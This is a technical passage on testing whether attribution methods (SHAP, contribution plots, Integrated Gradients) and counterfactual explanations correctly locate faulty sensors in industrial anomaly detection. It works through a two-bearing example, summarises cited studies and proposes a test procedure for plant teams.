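Partial decomposition, in the second row, multiplies each sensor's reconstruction error (before squaring) by the reading's distance from its average. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser derived a formula of the same form from the Shapley value, using the average as the reference reading, so some contribution plots were already SHAP attributions.

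Alcala and Qin also simulated 2,000 single-sensor faults of varying size on six sensors, this time with normal variation in the healthy ones. Among the faults that the reconstruction error detected, the ordinary bars picked the right sensor 78.3% of the time and reconstruction-based contributions 90.9%. An index that combines the reconstruction error with T² raised these figures to 95.3% and 97.9%. Switching to the combined index therefore improved on the ordinary bars' original accuracy more than switching to reconstruction-based contributions did.

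The guarantee does not hold when two sensors fail together. Van den Kerkhof and colleagues simulated this on six sensors driven by three hidden factors, with 3,000 faulty readings at each fault size. They compared the contributions with a one-sensor check, which picks the readings furthest from their own averages. For single faults, contributions beat this check only when the fault was small. For double faults, the check did better overall than all three kinds of contribution, and the ordinary error bars were right at most 7% of the time.

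They advise using contributions only if engineers can give the principal components a physical meaning. Otherwise, they advise using the multivariate model to detect the anomaly and then checking which individual readings are far from normal.

That advice is sensible for the faults they simulated, in which only the faulty sensors left their normal range. But suppose both bearings really are hot, at 3, and B's sensor is stuck at its average. The readings are A = 3 and B = 0, and the one-sensor check picks A, the healthy sensor. Partial decomposition, reconstruction-based contributions with the Mahalanobis score, and both versions of SHAP from the previous section also pick A. Alcala and Qin's guarantee doesn't apply because the healthy sensor isn't at its average.

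### Shapley values against a one-sensor check

Blum and colleagues asked whether the Shapley value locates a faulty sensor better than that sensor's reading alone. Their value function is the negative log density of the known readings. One test flags a sensor if its Shapley value passes a threshold, and the other flags it if v(i), the value function applied to that sensor's reading alone, passes a threshold.

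The two tests are provably identical when the sensors are independent. The joint density of independent readings is the product of their separate densities, so its logarithm is a sum. Learning sensor i's reading therefore adds v(i), whichever other readings are already known. The average over all coalitions is then also v(i), so the extra computation doesn't change the result.

A simulation of 20 million readings used two sensors with a correlation of 0.8 and faults only on the second. As the fault grew, the probability that the Shapley test flagged the healthy first sensor approached one. The one-sensor test flagged the first sensor at the same low rate throughout, because the fault didn't affect that sensor's readings.

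The bearing alert shows why. Leaving out constants, their value function gives 0 for A alone, 4.5 for B alone and 12.5 for both. A's share is

½ [v(A) + v(A and B) − v(B)] = ½ [0 + 12.5 − 4.5] = 4.0.

The disagreement between the two sensors is in v(A and B) but not in v(B), so half of it goes to A. It grows with the square of B's fault, and A's share grows with it:

| B's reading (A stays at 0) | A's share | B's share |
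|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| 6 | 16.0 | 34.0 |
| 10 | 44.4 | 94.4 |

B still comes first in every row. With two sensors, the difference between the shares is always v(B) − v(A), so a Shapley ranking is the same as a ranking by v alone. But a fixed threshold fails, because a dashboard that turns every sensor red above a share of, say, 5 would turn A red once B had drifted far enough, and an engineer might send someone to inspect both bearings.

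The result also depends on the value function. Conditional shares behave like the ones in the table. If A reads exactly its average, its interventional share stays at −0.5 however far B drifts. But if A is at −1, its share reaches 7.6 when B is at 6. About half of A's healthy readings are below average, so as B drifts upwards, the probability of wrongly flagging A approaches one half instead of one, but even one half is far too high.

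Fang and Blum (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of using the Shapley Value for Sensor Anomaly Localization*, studied an easier problem. Their value function compares how probable the readings are with and without a particular fault, so it requires knowing the size of the fault and that only one of the two sensors, here A, can have it. They report that the Shapley test makes fewer errors than the one-sensor test when the correlation is close to 1 and more when it is close to −1. For a fault of 0.75 standard deviations, the one-sensor test was wrong in 35% of their simulated cases, while the Shapley test was wrong in 17% at a correlation of 0.8 and in 40% at −0.8.

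The dependence on sign appears to be a mistake. Reversing B's scale, so that hotter means a lower number, turns a correlation of 0.8 into −0.8 without changing what we can infer about A from B's reading. The proof treats one coefficient as positive in both cases, but that coefficient changes sign with the correlation. Under Fang and Blum's own formula for the Shapley value, the error rate is 27.8% for both signs, and the Shapley test does better at every nonzero correlation. Using v(A and B) alone would lower the error rate slightly further, to 26.6%.

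With that correction, the two papers are consistent. B's reading helps show what A should be if B is known to be healthy, but if B may be faulty, the same correlation can let its fault affect A's share of the attribution. An engineer looking at a new alert seldom knows which case applies.

### Comparing attributions with technicians' labels

Sipple and Youssef tested on real equipment whether attributions point to the faulty sensors. Technicians picked the measurements that explained each fault, and the researchers divided a total blame of 1 equally among them. The attribution error is the absolute difference between this blame and the blame from the explanation method, averaged over all the sensors. They compared Integrated Gradients with SHAP and with LIME, which fits a simple model to the detector's scores near the alert.

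| Method | Ventilation unit | Aircraft engine |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 7.5% | 6.0% |
| SHAP | 13.1% | 7.4% |
| LIME | 13.8% | 12.8% |
| No blame on any sensor | 8.3% | 6.3% |

The last row is not in the paper but follows from the definition. The ventilation unit has 12 measurements, so a blank attribution has a total error of 1 and an average error of 1/12. The engine has 16, which gives 1/16. By this measure, SHAP was worse than no explanation on both machines, and Integrated Gradients was only slightly better than none. The average can be a little unfair, because a method that ranks the right sensor first is still penalized for every small share of blame it gives to the others. A ranking would have been more useful to a technician.

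The figures come from 406 anomalous observations on the ventilation unit and 448 on the engine, but these cover only two faults, a temperature sensor that failed intermittently and a fuel pump that partly failed in flight. The significance test treats each observation as separate evidence, although readings from the same fault on the same machine largely repeat one another. Integrated Gradients did better on these two faults, but two are too few to show how often it would do better on others. Its advantage may also come partly from Sipple and Youssef's choice of the nearest normal reading as its reference.

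### Introducing faults on purpose

A plant may need years to collect enough real faults, so researchers often create their own, which lets them know which device is at fault in every case. Much of this work comes from security research, where the "fault" is an attack that falsifies a sensor reading or takes over a valve. *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024) addresses a problem that maintenance engineers also face: the detector raises an alert without identifying the device behind it. Fung and colleagues modified a chemical plant simulator to generate more than 200 attacks and adapted eight attribution methods to several neural-network detectors. The large number of attacks also let them examine which properties of an attack affect the accuracy of the attributions.

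*Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) lists its method's results for 24 attacks on the water treatment plant described in the previous section, and localisation was uneven. The three highest-ranked devices included every attacked device in seven attacks and some of them in another seven. In the remaining ten they included none, so a technician who checked only those three would not have found an attacked device. Random guessing would do much worse, since three devices drawn from 44 would include any particular one about 7% of the time.

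In one attack on a valve at the plant's first stage, Franco de la Peña and colleagues found that ShaTS gave the highest share to a water-level sensor, while ordinary SHAP gave it to a flow sensor. Both methods missed the valve, but the sensors they ranked highest were in the right part of the plant and measure things that a valve can affect. In an attack on a valve at the fifth stage, ShaTS ranked a pressure sensor at that stage highest, while ordinary SHAP again ranked the first-stage flow sensor highest.

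*Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution* (2025) uses two measures that would also suit a plant. Top-k accuracy is how often the attacked device is among the k highest-ranked ones. Average rank divides the attacked device's position in the ranking by the number of devices, so 0.2 means the top fifth. The study scored only correctly detected attacks, excluding false positives. This is reasonable for measuring localisation, but maintenance engineers also receive explanations for false alarms, and these always point to some sensor.

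Injecting a fault by adding 3 to B's recorded temperature imitates a faulty sensor, but not an overheating bearing. If the bearing overheats, heat may spread to A, the load controller may respond, and several readings may change together. An edited recording contains none of these effects, so good results on it apply only to sensor faults. Simulators and test rigs can reproduce more of these effects.

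### Testing faithfulness by replacing readings

A deletion test replaces some sensors' readings with normal values and recomputes the anomaly score. If the attribution is faithful, replacing the readings of sensors with large shares of the attribution should lower the score most. The test needs no labels, so researchers can run it on any alert.

The result of a replacement test depends on which values are substituted. In the bearing alert, replacing B with its average lowers the score by 12.5, and replacing A with its average changes nothing. This matches the interventional shares (−0.5 for A, 12.0 for B) much better than the conditional ones (3.5 and 8.0). If the test instead replaces each reading with the value expected from the other sensor, changing A to 2.4 lowers the score by 8.0, and replacing B still lowers it by 12.5. The conditional shares then fit better, so each version of SHAP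 does well on the test that fills in readings the same way it does.

This affects the most thorough comparison on industrial data, *Assessment of Explainable Anomaly Detection for Monitoring of Cold Rolling Process* (2024). Jakubowski, Stanisz and colleagues simulated a mill that rolls steel strip through four stands. They generated 20,000 samples of 42 variables, 3% of them anomalous, and paired eight detectors with two settings each of SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals. To measure faithfulness, they replaced 20 randomly chosen variables with baseline values, repeated this 100 times, and correlated the replaced variables' total share of the attribution with the change in anomaly score.

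SHAP had the highest faithfulness with every detector. But this is unsurprising, because KernelSHAP also replaces sets of variables with background values. Counterfactuals were at a disadvantage because the researchers had to convert each one into an attribution by subtracting it from the original readings.

Jakubowski and colleagues created the anomalies themselves, so they knew which variables each one affected, but they never scored whether the explanations named those variables. They came closest when they remarked that SHAP's explanations of motor faults, which affect a single variable, were suitably concentrated when the detector was an autoencoder. Their isolation forest missed all 37 motor faults in the results by fault type. SHAP still had the best faithfulness score on that detector, but a faithful explanation is of little use to an engineer looking for a fault that the detector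 missed.

*Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection* (Elrashid, Deschênes and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of test on sound recordings from a real wood planer. Experts marked the abnormal seconds in 46 recordings of broken, stuck or uneven boards. The researchers trained an ordinary autoencoder and a masked one, which learns to fill in hidden patches of the sound, and applied six attribution methods to each. They measured localisation with an F-score, which falls when an attribution misses marked seconds or has peaks outside them. To measure faithfulness, they replaced the highlighted sound with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how far the error fell.

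The masked autoencoder was slightly worse than the ordinary autoencoder at detecting anomalies (an average AUC of 0.864 against 0.885 over five training runs) but gave better explanations on both tests. Its best F-score was 0.63, against 0.55 for the ordinary one. The ranking of methods depended on the test, as Integrated Gradients and GradSHAP, an approximation of SHAP that uses the detector's gradients, were more faithful than simple sensitivity maps but less precise about when the anomaly happened. The plain map of reconstruction errors was the most reliable overall.

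That last result is encouraging for dashboards that show only reconstruction errors, but the test may have favoured error maps, because replacing sound with its reconstruction removes exactly the differences they display. One version of the faithfulness test also replaced only segments that overlapped the experts' marks, which mixes the two kinds of test. Because Elrashid and colleagues left out recordings with unclear anomalies and their explanations point to a moment in time, the study doesn't show how well the error map would separate two related sensors.

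### Reading the detector's behaviour from the shares

Even a mathematically exact attribution may fail to answer simple questions about the detector. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider how a small change to one input would affect the output, for example whether a slightly higher reading would raise or lower the score. They study methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the alert's score and the background average. It is linear if, for a model that adds up separate functions of each input, each input's share depends only on its own function. Their main examples are SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

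Their theorem shows that for reasonably flexible models, including ordinary neural networks, no rule based on such shares can be guaranteed to answer the question better than random guessing. The shares must account for the whole difference between the alert and the background, so the detector's behaviour far from the alert can change them. As a result, many pairs of models have identical shares but behave in opposite ways near the alert.

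A neural network isn't needed to see the problem. With the average as the reference reading, A's share of the bearing score is exactly 0, which suggests that A doesn't matter. But raising A from 0 to 1 lowers the score from 12.5 to 7.2. A's conditional share is positive, at 3.5, which suggests that a higher A would raise the score, and this is wrong too. (Conditional SHAP isn't linear in the theorem's sense, because it can credit an input that the model ignores, so it has the weakness here without being covered by the proof.)

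Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the detector directly by changing the input many times and recording the output, which is usually easy on a plant's computer. The theorem concerns only how the detector responds, so SHAP may still often rank the faulty sensor first, but whether it does has to be measured.

Correlated sensors cause problems even for very simple models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that a single group of correlated inputs is enough to make attributions to individual inputs fail, and that attributions to groups can succeed on the same functions. Van den Kerkhof and colleagues similarly observed that contribution plots in effect highlight groups of correlated sensors. For the bearings, one share for the pair would be easier to defend than two, but the engineer would still have to find out which sensor was faulty.

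### Repeated runs, rival methods and the single good plot

Running the same explanation twice is a quick way to check whether its attributions are stable. If the software draws a new random background of 20 normal readings each time, A's interventional share in the bearing alert averages −0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.8. The share is positive in roughly a quarter of runs, so A appears to raise the score in those runs and lower it in the others. With 100 background readings, it is positive in about 7% of runs. B's share remains much larger with either background size.

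Jakubowski and colleagues tested a related property, the stability of explanations under small changes in the readings. They made ten slightly altered copies of each anomaly and recorded the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the readings. SHAP was the most stable method with most of their detectors, and counterfactuals were unstable, probably because the search for them is partly random. Cutting SHAP's background from 100 samples to 20 did no visible harm, which suggests that the bearing example's sensitivity isn't universal.

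Instability is a good reason to distrust an explanation, but a stable explanation may still be wrong every time. When ShaTS and ordinary SHAP attribute an attack on one valve to different devices, at least one of them is wrong, and in the valve attacks described above both were. Agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because they explain the same detector and can reproduce its mistakes. For example, when B's sensor is stuck at its average on a hot machine, almost every method in this section wrongly points to A.

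Papers and product demonstrations often show a single alert in which the sensor with the highest bar is a plausible cause. Jakubowski and colleagues complain that researchers commonly rely on such examples or on human judgement. Among the earlier industrial studies they cited, they found only one that had evaluated its explanations quantitatively. A single plausible plot proves very little, because a real fault usually disturbs several sensors and an engineer who already knows the diagnosis can find a reason why any of them should rank first. If five sensors would all look plausible, a method that picks one of them at random always produces a convincing plot but finds the faulty sensor only a fifth of the time.

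### A test procedure for a plant team

A team with a working detector, some maintenance records and a few weeks could test its attributions as follows.

1. **Write down the right answers first.** For each past fault, someone who has not seen the attributions should record the faulty sensor or component from the inspection report, and which sensors would count as a correct pointer to it. If two sensors are too closely related for anyone to separate them, treat them as one group.

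2. **Count faults, not readings.** An hour of alerts from one failing pump is one case. Even 20 separate faults leave a lot of uncertainty: a method that is right on 14 of them could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 48% to 85%.

3. **Add artificial faults to normal recordings.** Use offsets, slow drifts and frozen sensors, at several sizes, in every operating mode, and sometimes on two sensors at once. Frozen sensors are important because a test with offsets alone would miss the A = 3, B = 0 problem. Report these results separately from those for real machine faults.

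4. **Fix the settings before the final test.** Choose the value function, background data and grouping on some of the faults and keep the rest for testing. Otherwise the team will pick whichever settings happen to suit the answers.

5. **Include simple competitors.** Rank the sensors by distance from their own averages, by reconstruction error and by reconstruction-based contribution. Add a fixed list with the sensors that fail most often at the top. Compare top-1 and top-3 accuracy and average rank, and work out what random guessing would score.

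6. **Check faithfulness separately.** Replace the highest-ranked readings with normal values and see whether the score falls further than it does for randomly chosen sensors. Do this once with average values and once with values predicted from the other sensors. If the results differ a lot, the attribution depends heavily on how the software fills in missing readings.

7. **Repeat each explanation** with ten different random seeds and background samples, and record how often the top sensor changes.

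8. **Read the failures.** List every fault for which the right sensor was outside the top three, along with the sensor that took its place. Do the same for false alarms, where the best outcome may be that no sensor stands out.

If SHAP doesn't beat the one-sensor check on the held-out faults, the dashboard should show the one-sensor check, which is faster and easier to explain. If SHAP does better only on certain kinds of fault, the team can use it for those, provided the engineer can recognise them before knowing the diagnosis.

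## Generating and checking a counterfactual for an alert

A counterfactual gives the engineer a second set of readings instead of a list of shares. In the bearing alert, A reads 0 and B reads 3. If B had read 1.82, the score would have been just under the threshold of 4.605 and there would have been no alert. Anyone with access to the detector can confirm this by running it on the new readings. But many other readings would also have counted as normal, so the software needs a rule for choosing among them, and that rule largely determines what the engineer sees.

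### The search as an optimisation problem

Most methods build on a formula that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell published in 2017. As Cummins, Sommers and colleagues (2024) explain in *Explainable Anomaly Detection*, the software searches for the readings x′ that minimise

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where x is the actual readings, f the detector's output, y′ the desired output and d a measure of distance. The squared term is large while the output is far from its target, and d is large while the new readings are far from the real ones. The number λ sets the balance between them.

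An alert ends at any score below the threshold, so the target doesn't have to be an exact value. *Diverse Counterfactual Explanations for Anomaly Detection in Time Series* (Sulem, Donini and colleagues, 2022) replaces the squared term with max(0, f(x′) − c), which is zero once the score falls to a chosen level c.

A fixed λ can produce a counterfactual that doesn't clear the alert. Suppose the target for the bearings is exactly 4.605, λ is 1, and d is the sum of the changes to A and B. The minimum is then at B = 1.84, where the score is 4.70 and the alert is still on. Lowering B further would add more to the distance than it would remove from the squared term. With λ = 10 the score is 4.615, still too high. Wachter's version therefore keeps increasing λ, and many later methods aim below the threshold.

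### Measuring the quality of a counterfactual

Sulem and colleagues list four properties that most researchers want: validity, closeness, plausibility and a reasonable computing time. They add diversity. Studies of sensor data usually report some of these measures:

- Validity is the share of counterfactuals that the detector really does score as normal.
- Proximity is the size of the change, for example the average absolute change over all sensors and time steps.
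- Sparsity is the share of sensors that change. Some papers report the share that stay the same, so a high number can be good or bad.
- Plausibility is whether the new readings could have come from normal operation. Researchers estimate it with a second model, such as an isolation forest trained on normal data.
- Diversity applies to a set of counterfactuals and measures how much they differ from one another.

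The goals of closeness and plausibility conflict. If a sudden spike caused the alert, the closest counterfactual is a slightly smaller spike, but normal data may contain no spikes. A plausible counterfactual would then remove the spike completely, which is a bigger change.

### Three counterfactuals for the bearing alert

Lowering B to 1.82 clears the alert, and so does raising A to 2.13. The normal point closest in straight-line distance changes both readings, to about A = 0.54 and B = 2.22. All distances in the table except the Mahalanobis distance are in standard deviations.

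| Counterfactual | Sensors changed | Sum of changes | Straight-line distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0, B = 1.82 | 1 | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.97 |
| A = 2.13, B = 3 | 1 | 2.13 | 2.13 | 3.54 |
| A = 0.54, B = 2.22 | 2 | 1.32 | 0.95 | 2.08 |

Software that minimises the straight-line distance would show the engineer the last row. If it minimised the sum of changes or the Mahalanobis distance, it would show the first. If it minimised the number of sensors changed, lowering B and raising A would tie.

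The choice of units can also change the best counterfactual, even when the machine, detector and alert stay the same. Suppose that A normally varies by 1 °C and B by 5 °C, and that the software adds up changes in plain degrees. Lowering B now requires a change of 5.9 °C and raising A only 2.1 °C, so the best counterfactual is to raise A.

Raising bearing A's temperature clears the alert because the detector treats a gap between the two bearing temperatures as anomalous. The formula doesn't distinguish changing a reading from fixing a machine, so it allows this counterfactual even though heating bearing A would be useless as a repair and would leave bearing B just as hot.

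All three counterfactuals describe the detector accurately. One alert can have several equally good counterfactuals, which Sulem and colleagues call the Rashomon effect. Here, the three rows together are more informative than any one alone, because they show that the detector reacts to the gap between the bearings.

### Copying channels from a normal period

The easiest source of realistic values is the plant's own history. Ates, Aksar and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning on Multivariate Time Series Data*, use it in a method called CoMTE. The software finds past windows that resemble the alert and that the model correctly classifies as healthy. It then copies whole channels (one sensor's complete series) from one such window into the alert window until the model changes its answer. The quantity to minimise is

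(1 − p(x′))² + λ × (number of channels copied),

where p is the model's probability that the window is healthy.

Ates and colleagues prove that finding the best set of channels is NP-hard, so no fast method is likely to find it every time. Their main algorithm, which is greedy, tries each channel in turn, keeps the one that raises p the most, and repeats until p reaches 0.95. A quicker version starts from random sets of channels and improves them in small steps. An answer always exists, because copying every channel reproduces a window the model already accepts.

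Suppose the most similar normal reading for the bearings is A = 0.6, B = 2.1, with a score of 3.8. Copying only B gives a score of 6.1, and copying only A gives 9.0. Neither change alone clears the alert, so the software has to copy both values, and the engineer gets a complete past reading.

The researchers tested CoMTE on three sets of supercomputer monitoring data, with up to 839 channels, and on one set of recorded arm gestures. CoMTE explained a memory leak with two channels, while SHAP spread its shares over 187 inputs. These counts aren't directly comparable because the model used 11 statistics from each channel, but 187 inputs must come from at least 17 channels. CoMTE usually needed fewer than three channels, but sometimes as many as ten. When the researchers explained simple models whose inputs they knew, neither CoMTE nor SHAP named a channel that the model didn't use.

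They also used it to find out what would have made an autoencoder raise an alert for a network fault it had missed. Six network channels had to rise together. Changing the number of packets without changing the number of smaller units inside them had no effect, so a search that changed one channel at a time would have found nothing.

Ates and colleagues argue that copied channels are always feasible, since the same system produced them. Sulem and colleagues object that copying only some channels can break the correlations between sensors. They are right, because real readings from different times may form a combination that never occurred. For example, a counterfactual could combine high load with one bearing temperature recorded at low load, and only a good detector would reject it.

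Cummins and colleagues used CoMTE on vibration data from PRONOSTIA, a test rig that wears out bearings. In their example, the counterfactual keeps horizontal acceleration within about ±2, and they suggest that a maintainer would learn to put less stress on the bearing in that direction. But they had labelled data as anomalous when its overall vibration was more than three standard deviations above average, so a counterfactual with less vibration mostly repeats that rule.

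### Searching with gradients

For a neural network, software can calculate how a small change in each reading affects the score, then adjust the readings step by step to lower it. Sulem and colleagues continue the search after finding the first valid version and collect every valid version it produces. They pick up to 100 at regular intervals and draw them over the original data, coloured by score, so the user sees a range of acceptable curves.

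The formula also penalises jumps between one time step and the next, on the assumption that normal data are smoother than anomalies. One version of the method can change the readings freely, while another can only replace each reading with a weighted average of its neighbours in time. Both versions need gradients, so neither works with an isolation forest. For detectors without gradients, the method instead forecasts the window from the readings before it and keeps the forecasts that the detector accepts as normal.

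The tests covered two detectors and four public data sets. On single-channel performance data from internet companies, the methods failed to produce a valid counterfactual for 3.5% to 19.6% of anomalies, while a crude baseline failed for about half. On server data with 38 channels, every version had no failures with one detector but failed for 17% to 43% of anomalies with the other. A plant team therefore can't rely on a published validity figure unless it came from a similar detector.

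The server data also recorded which channels each fault had affected, so Sulem and colleagues could check whether their sparse counterfactuals changed the right ones. With the detector that did better on this check, 61% to 68% of the changed channels had been affected by the fault, but the counterfactuals changed only 7% to 28% of the affected channels. With the other detector, only about a fifth of the changed channels had been affected. A short list of changed sensors is easy to read, but these results give little reason to treat it as a list of faulty sensors.

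The forecasts scored highest on two of the three plausibility measures. Both measures came from the same forecasting model, as the researchers acknowledge, so the scores are weak evidence of how an engineer would judge the forecasts.

### Choosing the sensors before the search

A gradient search tends to change every sensor's readings slightly, which hides the interesting changes among trivial ones. *Counterfactual Explanation for Auto-Encoder Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Srinivasan, Ravi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by letting the search change only the sensors whose reconstruction error stays high for more than 90% of the window.

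The researchers used two data sets. SKAB has eight signals from a water pump test rig, and the other has 11 signals from a truck. In one truck example, signal 7 had gone flat. The counterfactual restored its correlation with signal 8 to 0.93, close to the normal 0.99, and the researchers concluded that the sensor was broken. In a SKAB example with an unbalanced rotor, the counterfactual reduced the readings of both accelerometers and left the other signals unchanged.

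Shi, Srinivasan and Pashami, in *Counterfactual Explanation for Anomaly Detection using Graph Neural Network*, choose sensors using a detector that learns which sensors are related. They take the two sensors with the highest anomaly scores and add one related sensor. Their data come from SWaT, the small water treatment plant used in the earlier attribution tests, and WADI, a water distribution system with 128 sensors.

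Each table cell gives the share of counterfactuals that were valid, followed by the share of signals changed. The reconstruction column uses the model's own output as the counterfactual.

| Data | Reconstruction | Search over all signals | Search over chosen signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| SKAB pump rig | 100%, 100% | 72%, 100% | 67%, 16% |
| Truck | 100%, 100% | 93%, 99% | 99%, 17% |
| SWaT | 100%, 100% | 90%, 77% | 97%, 5% |
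| WADI | 0.2%, 100% | 51%, 16% | 57%, 0.9% |

Choosing sensors first makes the counterfactuals much shorter and usually no less valid. But a third of them still failed on SKAB, and more than two in five failed on WADI. An engineer should never see a failed counterfactual without a message that the search didn't succeed.

A valid counterfactual also doesn't show that the alert was real. Srinivasan and colleagues' detector raised 4,361 alerts on SKAB, and 1,573 of them were false. Their method found valid counterfactuals for 68% of the true alerts and 68% of the false ones.

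Shi and colleagues conclude that knowing how the sensors are related is crucial, but their results are less clear. With three sensors on SWaT, adding a related sensor gave 97.4% validity, against 95.7% for taking the three sensors with the highest scores. On WADI, adding a related sensor did slightly worse, at 57.2% against 59.0%. The number of sensors mattered much more. On SWaT, going from one sensor to two raised validity from 42% to 97%.

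Choosing sensors by reconstruction error also reintroduces smearing. In the bearing alert, the two sensors have equal PCA errors, so this selection would keep both, and the search could still change the healthy one.

### The reconstruction as a shortcut

An autoencoder already produces a normal-looking version of every window, so using that version as the counterfactual takes no extra work. The PCA reconstruction (1.5, 1.5) is also a valid counterfactual for the original bearing detector, which gives it a score of 1.25, well below the threshold. But like the equal error bars, it doesn't show which bearing is hot.

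Srinivasan and colleagues expect reconstructions to be inherently valid because they resemble the training data. This held on both of their data sets and on SWaT, but almost every reconstruction was invalid on WADI, even with the same type of detector as on SWaT. Running the detector again on each alert's reconstruction takes almost no time and shows whether it is valid.

### Normal data plus a corruption

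Engineers often describe an anomaly by comparing it with something familiar, such as a normal Monday with a spike at 4:30 a.m. *PUPAE* (Der, Yeh and colleagues, 2024) documents such comparisons in technical writing from several fields and presents a method to generate them. The method finds the most similar normal period in the training data, then tries a short list of corrections on the anomaly, including smoothing it, stretching it in time, removing a trend, removing a change of level and ignoring a short section.

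For each correction, the method divides the anomaly's distance to the normal period after the correction by its distance before. It选择s the correction with the lowest ratio and gives the opposite of that correction as the explanation. In recordings of feeding insects, for example, removing a slight upward trend cut the distance from 8.7 to 0.93, so the explanation is that the anomaly looks normal apart from an added trend. Ignoring part of the data would always shorten the distance, so the method adds a penalty for doing so.

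Experimenters slowed a cooling fan's blade with magnets, and PUPAE described the resulting anomaly as normal data with its time scale changed by 9.1%. In electricity demand data, it labelled one anomaly a spike and another a dropout. Der and colleagues point out that these labels could help set priorities, because a dropout often means a faulty sensor, while a spike may be a real event such as a lightning strike.

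They also inserted eight kinds of anomaly into 9,600 series. The detector found 7,831 of them, and PUPAE named the right kind for 84.4% of those. Accuracy varied a lot between kinds:

| Inserted anomaly | Detected | Named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 1,200 | 100% |
| Change of speed | 1,200 | 100% |
| Added trend | 996 | 99% |
| Spike | 470 | 63% |
| Change of level | 1,173 | 57% |
| Local shifts in timing | 907 | 44% |

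PUPAE correctly named the remaining two kinds, series flipped left to right or upside down, at least 96% of the time. These flips are probably rare in a plant, but changes of level are common, for example when a sensor develops an offset. PUPAE often described those as a trend or a change of speed. It also called a third of the spikes noise, which could undermine the kind of prioritising Der and colleagues have in mind.

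PUPAE works separately from the detector, so it is easy to add to an existing system, but it doesn't check that the corrected data would no longer trigger an alert. Its explanations describe the data and may not match what caused the detector to raise the alert.

### Counterfactuals for a predicted lifetime

*SurvCF(t)*, by Karazian, Papapetrou and colleagues (2026), explains predictions of how long a machine will last rather than anomaly alerts. The user asks for an improvement, say 20% more predicted life, and the software searches for a small change to recent readings that would produce it. Several of its safeguards would also suit anomaly alerts. Engineers mark each input as editable or fixed. Changed values must stay within limits taken from the training data, and the search penalises combinations of values that are further from normal than the original. The software then undoes the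 smallest changes one by one while the target is still met, and a separate isolation forest checks whether the result is plausible.

Even with these safeguards, the results were mixed. On simulated jet engines from NASA's C-MAPSS data, validity was 73% for a 5% improvement, but only 27% of those valid counterfactuals passed the plausibility check. Plausibility is given as above 0.77 throughout in the paper's conclusion, but its C-MAPSS results range from 0.20 to 0.53. On a newer set of simulated engines, validity was 92% for improvements of 5% and 10%, but fell to 8% for a 30% improvement and zero for 50%. The percentages are consistent with test groups of only 15 and 13 engines.

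The third data set came from real Scania trucks. Validity was 38% at best, and the average counterfactual changed at least 84% of the editable activity counters. In the paper's worked example, changing three of eight counters raised a truck's predicted life from 77 to 97 time units. At that target, the method succeeded for only 18% of trucks and usually had to change nearly every counter, so the example is much better than a typical result.

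### Faster and more readable counterfactuals

Srinivasan and colleagues ran 75,000 steps of gradient search, which may be too slow for a busy plant. *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* (Li, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues, 2026) trains a model in advance to produce a counterfactual in one step, and reports high validity on 13 benchmark data sets. *ConceptCF* (Jutte, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) changes properties that people can name, such as the overall scale of a movement or the strength of a frequency band. That could suit vibration data, since engineers already think about it in terms of frequencies.

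Seifi, Ibrahimi and colleagues (2025) report in *GenFacts* that existing counterfactual methods for multichannel data often produce invalid or implausible results. Their generative model improved plausibility by 18.7%, but they tested it on radar recordings of gestures and on handwriting, so it is unknown whether the gain would carry over to machine faults.

### Impossible readings and changes nobody can make

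A counterfactual search can produce readings that no machine could give. In one attack on SWaT, the attackers set a flow reading to zero, and a pump switched off in response. Shi and colleagues' counterfactual raised both values. The data record the pump's state as 1 or 2, but a gradient search treats it as a continuous number and can stop at 1.6.

A plant team can catch many such errors with simple rules about each sensor's range, how fast its reading can change, which values are on/off states, and any balance that must hold, such as between flow in and flow out. The team should also measure the distance from the counterfactual to the nearest real normal window at the same load. A second model is useful as a further check, but it should differ from the detector. The search has already found a counterfactual that the detector scores as normal, so that score isn't evidence that the counterfactual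 is plausible.

Other counterfactuals are physically possible but change something that nobody can set directly, such as vibration or bearing temperature, which result from how a machine runs. Before using any of these methods, the team should write down who could change each sensor's reading, and how. The software can then hold constant the readings that nobody can change, as SurvCF(t) does. Cummins and colleagues also let the user reject an impractical change and ask for another.

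For the bearings, this list would be empty because neither temperature has a control, so no available action changes the readings directly. The software can still show B = 1.82 as the detector's expected reading, provided the screen doesn't present it as an instruction.

### Answers that shift or barely clear the threshold

Small changes in the readings can leave no counterfactual that changes A alone. When B is 3.00, raising A to 2.13 clears the alert, but when B is 3.04, no value of A clears it because the lowest possible score is 4.62, which still triggers the alert. Readings of B taken a minute apart could easily differ by 0.04.

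Ates and colleagues measure stability by comparing each window with its most similar real neighbours, while Jakubowski and colleagues used altered copies in the steel mill tests. CoMTE was more stable than SHAP and LIME on the neighbour measure, perhaps because it uses real windows instead of random samples. The steel mill counterfactuals were unstable. A team can run a simple version of the check by explaining ten neighbouring windows and counting how often the same sensors change.

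Retraining is a separate risk. Suppose the plant retrains the bearing detector on newer data and its estimate of the correlation rises from 0.80 to 0.85. All three counterfactuals from the first table would now raise an alert:

| Counterfactual | Score before retraining | Score after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| A = 0, B = 1.82 | 4.6 | 6.0 |
| A = 2.13, B = 3 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| A = 0.54, B = 2.22 | 4.6 | 5.7 |
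| A = 0, B = 1.29 | 2.3 | 3.0 |

The team can test for this in advance by training five detectors on different samples of normal data and running each counterfactual through all of them. A counterfactual that fails on two or three of the five depends on which sample the detector was trained on.

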